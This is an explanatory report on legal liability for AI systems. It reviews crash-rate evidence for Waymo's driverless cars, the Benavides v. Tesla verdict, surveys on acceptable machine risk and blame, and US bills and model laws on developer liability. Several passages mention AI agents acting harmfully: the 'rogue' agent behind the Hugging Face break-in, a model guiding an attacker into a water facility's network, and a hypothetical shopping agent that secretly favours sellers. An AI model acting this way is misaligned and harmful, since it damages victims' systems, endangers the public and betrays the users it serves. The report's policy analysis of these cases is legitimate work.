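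The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from small test fleets, much safer cars would arrive sooner and waiting would do less harm. The benefit also depends on people being willing to use a car that is only 10% safer than average, and surveys suggest that most aren't.

Nobody has really tested either policy since 2017. Companies began with small fleets in a few cities. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both programmes shut down. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

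### Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Much of the peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found that the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper by mostly the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers had.

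The newest independent study is *Rise of the machines*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This matters because companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

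Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, including drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers the most miles.

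| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with | Difference for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss Re's claims study | 25.3 million | All human drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Swiss Re's claims study | 25.3 million | Drivers of the latest cars | 86% fewer property-damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas | 68% fewer reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
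| Waymo | 271.3 million | Human drivers, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

These results agree well enough to conclude that Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. If humans drove a million of those miles instead, there would be about 3 more injury crashes by Waymo's figures, or about 1.2 more by the institute's.

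The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's estimate is higher partly because it allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

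Crashes by driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of crashes by several companies' driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes by human drivers. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars prevents injuries, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't show better driving.

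Jang also found better evidence that driverless cars drive well. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, they hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

The data is much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the institute's data were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, which could easily be luck.

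The average driver is also a lower standard than the careful and competent driver that Britain proposes. Waymo has compared how well its software avoids collisions with how well an unimpaired, attentive driver does, but says there isn't enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. It also treats whether its cars are "safe enough" as a separate question from whether they beat the average.

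### Why this evidence may not apply to other agents

Waymo's safety record doesn't apply to all self-driving software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source system, Autoware.Universe, in simulations and on a test track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. A rule that assumed all driverless cars were as safe as Waymo's would allow cars running Autoware.Universe onto the road.

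General-purpose agents are harder to assess than self-driving cars. Waymo's cars do one job in a few cities without much snow, but a general agent does many jobs, and a good record at one is weak evidence about the others.

Researchers also need to measure how much work an agent does, and general agents have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Even for driverless cars, mileage data are incomplete because companies don't have to publish them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate American driverless mileage in 2025 from Waymo's occasional announcements and guesses about its market share. It arrived at 187 million miles, with about 5.4 incidents involving injury or damage per million miles.

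Crashes are also hard to miss, and American companies must report them to the government, but an agent's wrong advice or deletion of a file may go unnoticed for months. Even for driverless cars, IIHS president David Harkey thinks current data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The refill agent resembles a car much more than a general agent does, because it does one job and its developer can count the refills. The argument that a strict bar leads to more deaths should therefore carry more weight for agents like this one, once they have a track record. For an agent without one, nobody knows whether sending the work back to people would increase injuries or reduce them.

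### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (ifeng, 2026, citing Electrek). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

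Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $129 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the ruling would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

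The case shows that a developer can owe enormous damages even when a person was mainly at fault. It doesn't show that jurors hold machines to a higher standard than people, because Autopilot needed an attentive driver and the jury gave the driver about twice as much of the blame as Tesla. Most of the damages were punishment for Tesla's conduct, and jurors had seen internal evidence and heard how the company marketed Autopilot, according to Electrek. A developer with a safer product and more cautious advertising might have fared much better.

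### How safe people want machines to be

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans in total. The first asked 1,745 people how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car, or a human driver for a company like Uber, would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of those asked about the self-driving car would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver, the threshold for release under RAND's most permissive policy.

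One reason is that people think they drive very well. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they do. People who rated their own driving higher also demanded more from the car.

The second study asked 896 people to rank drivers and cars by percentile and found much the same pattern. The third, with 1,925 people, tried to correct the bias by telling half of them that most people overestimate their own abilities. Those who were told this lowered their ratings of their own driving by 12 percentile points and demanded less from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overall, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

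Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues asked a similar question in terms of acceptable risk. Tech Wire Asia's *How safe is ‘safe enough’ for self-driving cars?* reports that they found people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The refill agent would meet such a standard only with Fix A, which makes it nearly seven times as safe as the pharmacists instead of 2.5 times.

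These survey answers are all about hypothetical machines. Shariff and colleagues note that real passengers are often nervous at first but quickly become comfortable in the car, so surveys may overstate how much safety people would insist on in practice.

### Whom people blame

People also judge machines more harshly after an accident. In other experiments by Liu's team, participants read about crashes of partly automated cars, caused by either the automation or the human driver. They blamed the automation and its manufacturer for a crash it caused more than they blamed a driver for a crash the driver caused, and they wanted more compensation for the victim. They also considered the automation's crashes more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed. The team calls this "blame attribution asymmetry", according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's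 Automated System More Than Its Driver*.

The difference may depend partly on what people assume. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, by Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,647 participants, who blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers when the accident's details were unspecified. Blame depended heavily on how much effort participants thought the driver or car had made to prevent the accident. If people assume that a machine could have done more, evidence in court about what it could actually do might reduce the difference.

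Mock-jury studies in medicine show that AI can also raise the standard people are held to. Bernstein and colleagues gave American adults eligible for jury duty a hypothetical case about a radiologist who missed something on a scan. According to Xi and Shroff's (2025) summary, participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had spotted the problem, and less likely if they also saw data on the AI's accuracy. A radiologist who knows this may be tempted to follow the AI even when it is wrong.

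AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on a 2026 study in which mock jurors considered a hypothetical case. The radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had used AI-assisted double reads instead of a single read.

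These experiments measure how individuals react to short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear experts, see evidence for days and have to agree with one another. The results are decent evidence that developers can expect some extra blame, but they don't reliably show how much a court would add to the damages.

### A bias to correct, or a reason for a higher bar?

Some of the preference for safer machines looks like a mistake. Most participants in the second study by Shariff and colleagues thought they were in the top quarter of drivers, which can't be true of most people. People also react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Unless that harm is much worse than the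 disease, they chose about twice the risk. A legal standard based on this reaction would put people at greater risk.

But there are sensible reasons to want more than a small improvement on the average. A sober, careful driver is already safer than average and could be less safe in a car that is only 10% safer than average. Likewise, a patient whose own pharmacist injures 0.2 people per million refills would be slightly worse off with the refill agent, which injures 0.3. New systems also have short records, so an agent that seems 10% safer may be more dangerous, and asking for a margin protects against that.

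Who bears the risk also matters. Someone who doesn't trust a driverless taxi can take an ordinary one, so their caution isn't a good reason to stop everybody else from riding. Pedestrians have no such choice, which makes their preferences more relevant to the law. But human drivers hit pedestrians too, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

The public's preferences therefore seem to justify requiring a margin of safety from untested agents and comparing agents with careful people where the data allows it, but they don't justify keeping out an agent that has clearly become safer than the people it would replace.

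### Public trust and the people who get hurt

A stricter bar could also save lives by preventing a backlash. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Polls by the American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after the fatal Uber crash. RAND's case for early release is much weaker if one bad accident can delay adoption by years.

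The same arithmetic can favour a higher bar. If a scandal made every pharmacy drop the refill agent for a year, patients would suffer 17 extra injuries. A precaution that cut the chance of such a scandal by 10 percentage points would prevent 1.7 injuries on average, which is more than Fix B prevents directly in a year. But the evidence is about how people react to accidents, and it doesn't show that strict liability for developers would make people trust agents more. Guaranteed compensation might reassure some people, but the failure of the debiasing experiment suggests that their demands for safe machines don't change easily.

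Better average safety also doesn't help the patients whom the agent injures. The 3 people a year who get hurt even with Fix A may be people whom a pharmacist would have served safely. That is a good reason to compensate them, but not to keep the agent out, because compensating them costs far less than the avoided injuries would have.

Compensation is a less satisfactory remedy if an agent repeatedly harms the same kind of person. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the true difference could have been anything from a 62% reduction to nearly a fourfold increase. In Waymo's larger dataset, its cars had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers did. If the early figure had held up, the best response would have been to require a fix to how the cars handle cyclists,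 since taking them off the road would also have exposed pedestrians and passengers to more crashes by human drivers.

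## American bills and model laws on AI liability

No federal law sets out who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, and the proposed laws use different standards. Some classify AI as a product but still require victims to prove something close to negligence. The AI LEAD Act does this for most design claims, though it also includes a strict-liability ground of uncertain scope. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. California already bars companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, but plaintiffs there still have to prove negligence or a defect.

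The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were arguing that existing law is enough. Existing law often requires proof of fault, and Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

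### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and in Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why AI should be any different. The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would let an injured person sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

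- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system broke a specific promise that the developer had made about it.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it.

The first two grounds are negligence. The last is strict liability, because the developer has to pay even if it used "all possible care".

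A plaintiff who challenges the design must also prove a reasonable alternative design, a requirement copied almost word for word from the 1998 restatement. The bill also adopts the restatement's malfunction rule and its exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs.

It is unclear whether plaintiffs need an alternative design when they rely on strict liability. The requirement applies to claims that a system is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", which sounds like the strict ground, but the bill then refers to the ground about reasonable care. Courts could resolve this in two ways:

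1. They could hold that the strict ground needs no alternative design. Its wording comes from section 402A, the 1965 rule, so they might apply the consumer-expectations test. Few plaintiffs would then have a reason to prove carelessness.
2. They could hold that every design claim needs an alternative design, because plaintiffs could otherwise avoid the requirement just by choosing a different ground. The strict ground would then mainly cover rare cases such as a corrupted copy of a model.

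Suppose the refill agent already has Fix A and sends a patient the wrong sedative. The patient could well win on the first reading but would probably lose on the second, because the only safer design is Fix B, which costs more than it saves. Up to $3 million a year in compensation could depend on how one cross-reference in the bill is read.

Other parts of the bill clearly help plaintiffs. It covers financial losses, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's sales agent could sue. Successful plaintiffs could recover reasonable legal fees, which would make smaller claims more practical. Developers could not use their contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. The law would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier.

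The bill is much easier on deployers. A pharmacy chain that used the refill agent as its developer intended would owe nothing under the bill if the developer could pay and was a party to the case. The chain would be liable if it had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. This is nearly the opposite of treating the agent as an employee, which would make the chain liable for the agent's mistakes. But the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so an injured patient could probably still sue the chain for its own negligence.

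### What defence lawyers dislike about it

Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, criticised the bill on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies. One complaint is that the bill puts every kind of strict liability claim under the single heading "defective condition" without explaining what a defect in software is. This complaint seems right, and the unclear cross-reference makes the problem worse.

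Lanphear also objects to the bill's definition of harm, which includes reputational injury and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". It is unclear how a plaintiff would prove such distortion, since effective advertisements change people's behaviour, as do recommendation systems that keep them scrolling.

Another criticism concerns the malfunction rule. A model's output depends on its training, its safeguards and what the user typed, so Lanphear doubts that courts can say which accidents "ordinarily" result from a defect. This is a real problem when even the best versions of an agent make occasional mistakes. Lanphear adds that the rule is broader than the usual state version, which requires plaintiffs to rule out other reasonable explanations. But the bill's wording closely follows the 1998 restatement, so the rule is less of a departure than Lanphear suggests.

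The same is true of the bill's rule on regulatory violations. A system that violates a safety law is automatically defective with respect to the danger the law addresses. Lanphear points out that this is harsher than the new EU directive, which creates only a presumption of defect that the company can rebut. But the 1998 restatement already treats violations in much the same way, and few American safety rules apply to AI agents so far.

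Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written. States have traditionally governed product liability, and opponents used a filibuster to block a national product law in the 1980s.

### The Future of Life Institute's product bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute offered legislators two model bills. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, written for states, would declare the most capable AI models to be products, even if they learn after sale or reach customers as an online service. That would settle most of the argument over product status, including the objection that products are supposed to be static. The act would also count a model's outputs as part of the product, but a state can't override the First Amendment, so a court that considered those outputs protected speech might not apply that clause.

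The bill has no test of its own for defects. Courts would use the state's existing tests, so a plaintiff in Michigan might still need an alternative design while one in Kansas relied on consumer expectations. But courts everywhere would also have to consider some additional factors:

- **Control.** Could a person realistically have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time? A stop button that nobody could reach in time would not be enough to clear the developer.
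- **Safety and security.** Did the companies involved take reasonable steps to prevent theft and misuse, and to monitor the model after release?
- **Testing.** Were the tests before release reasonably thorough and independent?

The last two factors mainly concern how careful the companies were. They partly address Ramakrishnan's objection that product law deals badly with careless testing, because a jury could treat poor testing as evidence of a defect. But they also make the product standard look even more like negligence. It isn't clear whether a plaintiff who proved poor testing would also have to show that better testing would have prevented the injury.

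The strongest part of the bill may be its rule on records, which would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume the worst about what they would have shown. This would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for dangers, because a developer that never tested its model would have no results to produce.

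The bill excludes models built only for one well-defined task in a restricted setting, so it would not cover a refill agent trained from scratch. If the agent was built on a general-purpose model, the bill could cover that model, and both the agent's developer and the model's developer might be liable. An injured patient could then collect the full damages from either company whose conduct helped cause the harm, and that company could recover a share from the other.

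### Strict liability for catastrophes

The other model bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and deployers and users would be exempt. According to the Future of Life Institute, harm counts as catastrophic if it involves any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
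- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including ones caused by modified versions.

Counting harm over 12 months could produce odd results for a very popular model. Suppose a general-purpose model handled 2 billion refills a year as safely as the refill agent with Fix A. It would cause about 600 serious injuries, while pharmacists would have caused about 4,000 for the same refills. If courts added up unrelated accidents, the model would pass the catastrophe threshold despite preventing 3,400 injuries. Strict liability might still be a good way to compensate those 600 people, but it would be strange for their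 rights to depend on whether 500 others were also hurt that year.

The institute's summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance, so victims of a real catastrophe might still go unpaid if the developer went bankrupt.

### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hawley called agents "a product" and argued that their makers should be responsible "if you make that product in a reckless kind of way", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

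A recklessness standard differs from product liability. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence and much harder to prove than a defect. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) nevertheless describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability. Politicians who say that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers may have quite different rules in mind.

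Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep developing AI. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim said voluntary promises would not be enough. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

The witnesses differed mainly over which tools Congress should use:

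| Witness | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Paul Ohm, law professor at Georgetown | Strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths from AI cyber incidents, and a new right to sue over AI hacking |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Independent researchers with employee-level access to test models during development |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Disclosure of incident logs and computing use, and possibly limits on self-improvement research |
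| Chris Painter, METR | More public disclosure of models' abilities and of incidents |

Ohm also thought existing tort law could help a good deal, because judges can adapt old principles to new technology. But many hacking laws require proof of intent, which is a serious obstacle, Roll Call reports. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would therefore amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, to let victims of an agent's attack sue its developer or deployer.

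Ohm's strict liability would probably not have helped Hugging Face, since nobody was physically hurt. It could apply to an attack on a water system. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the senators about an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network.

The recommendations for testing and disclosure would complement liability. A victim who can read an incident log has a much better chance of proving what went wrong, and independent tests can find a problem before it harms anyone.

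### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The day after the hearing, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its main provisions:

- **Operators** would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
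- **Developers** would face the same liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.
- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could bring cases against both.

"Reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are terms from negligence law. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a bill aimed at "reckless design". Negligence is easier to prove than recklessness, so if the reports are accurate, the final proposal is tougher on developers than the one he described. Making carelessness a crime is also unusual, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

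The bill would help companies that suffer only financial losses. The existing hacking law lets some victims sue, and it counts the cost of investigating an attack and restoring systems as a loss. A company in Hugging Face's position might therefore avoid the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses from a careless stranger. The company would still have to prove that the missing safeguard was reasonable.

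The bill covers only hacking, so it does not help a patient who gets the wrong sedative. It could apply to the Australian's gym agent if the same thing happened in the United States, but the user would probably not be liable unless he knew what the agent was likely to do.

Reports conflict on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have. LaCasse mentions only plans to introduce it, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced".

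### Two other federal proposals

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would make the bill stricter than either the Hawley-Murphy bill or the ordinary design claims in the AI LEAD Act.

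The focus on third parties makes sense. Unlike a pharmacy that buys an agent, the pedestrian hit by a drowsy patient has no chance to compare agents beforehand or negotiate over who pays for mistakes.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 as S. 5051 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), borrows an idea from the law on people. Under an earlier draft, as summarised by Warner (2026), AI agents would have to act openly and in the user's best interest, much as a human agent owes loyalty to a client. That duty could help a user whose shopping agent secretly favoured certain sellers. It would do less for bystanders, since an agent can serve its user well while harming somebody else.

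### State laws and safe harbours

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else's carelessness. The law rules out the argument Air Canada made about its chatbot, but it doesn't make companies liable for every mistake, so a patient suing over a refill must still prove negligence or a defect.

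The Future of Life Institute's product bill goes further than AB 316 by also barring the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. That could conflict with the bill's reliance on existing state law, because many states hold manufacturers responsible only for foreseeable design risks. A judge would have to decide whether a developer could still argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

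A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, combined the person standard with strict liability for developers. If a model injured someone who wasn't using it, by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, the developer could be liable no matter how carefully it had built the model. This is close to treating the developer as the agent's employer. The bill did not pass that year.

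Other proposals would protect developers. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems. Developers would first have to publish technical information about the systems, including their known weaknesses.

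The RISE Act's protection for developers seems reasonable if the professional can catch the mistake, but less so if a pharmacist has fifteen seconds to approve each refill. The patient would recover nothing if a careful pharmacist would also have missed the error, because the developer would be protected and the pharmacist would have met the professional standard. A certification defence has a similar weakness, because a model can pass a good inspection and still have a fault that a cheap fix would have removed.

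### Attempts to override state law

Since most tort law is state law, a federal ban on state AI laws could affect who pays for accidents even if it never mentioned liability. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

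Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a narrower draft bill in June 2026. It would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

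Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone from farmers to software companies, so it probably doesn't "target" AI development. A state version of the Future of Life Institute's bills might, because it would apply only to companies that develop advanced models. AB 316 is harder to classify, since it is specifically about AI but covers users as well as developers. If the wording became law, companies would have a strong incentive to argue that it blocked state lawsuits too, so Congress should settle the question in the text.

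The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach. It would create a national minimum and let states give victims stronger protection.

### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may decide many of these questions before legislators do, and the American Law Institute is preparing guidance for judges. Its council approved a project on AI liability in October 2024. The project aims to identify principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines", according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

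The institute chose to write Principles because there were too few AI cases to summarise in a restatement, as Geistfeld explains in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Neither Principles nor restatements bind courts, but judges adopted much of section 402A after the institute published it.

The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would cover the patient who receives the wrong sedative but not the customer defrauded by a sales agent. The institute may consider a broader approach later.

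Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are leading the project. In their separate work, Geistfeld favours strict liability for malfunctions and Ramakrishnan favours negligence, but both approaches would make it easier for victims to win after an obvious malfunction.

The project's other participants include Sharkey, several federal judges, plaintiffs' lawyers, and lawyers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The companies know a lot about how models fail, but they have a large financial interest in the outcome. Only members and participants can read the drafts, so outsiders can't yet tell which standard the project favours.

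### The proposals compared

Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Standard | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence plus an alternative design for most design claims, with a separate strict ground | Mainly the developer | Carelessness and a safer design, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
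| Future of Life Institute's product bill | The state's own defect tests, with added factors | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defect that caused the harm | Model bill |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Strict liability | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused catastrophic harm | Model bill |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Negligence for developers, knowledge for operators | Developers and operators | Harm from hacking, plus missing safeguards or the operator's knowledge | Announced October 2026, reports conflict on introduction |
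| CLAIM Act | Strict liability | Developers | Harm from the AI system, but not carelessness | Draft released October 2026 |
| RISE Act | Conditional protection for developers | Often the professional who used the system | The professional's negligence, or that the developer lost its protection | Introduced June 2025, not enacted |
| California's AB 316 | No new standard, but no autonomy defence | Whoever is liable under existing law | Negligence, a defect or another existing claim | In force since January 2026 |
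| Rhode Island's S 358 | The person standard for the model, strict liability for the developer | Developers | That the model did something that would be a tort or crime in a person | Did not pass in 2025 |
| American Law Institute's Principles | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public | In progress |
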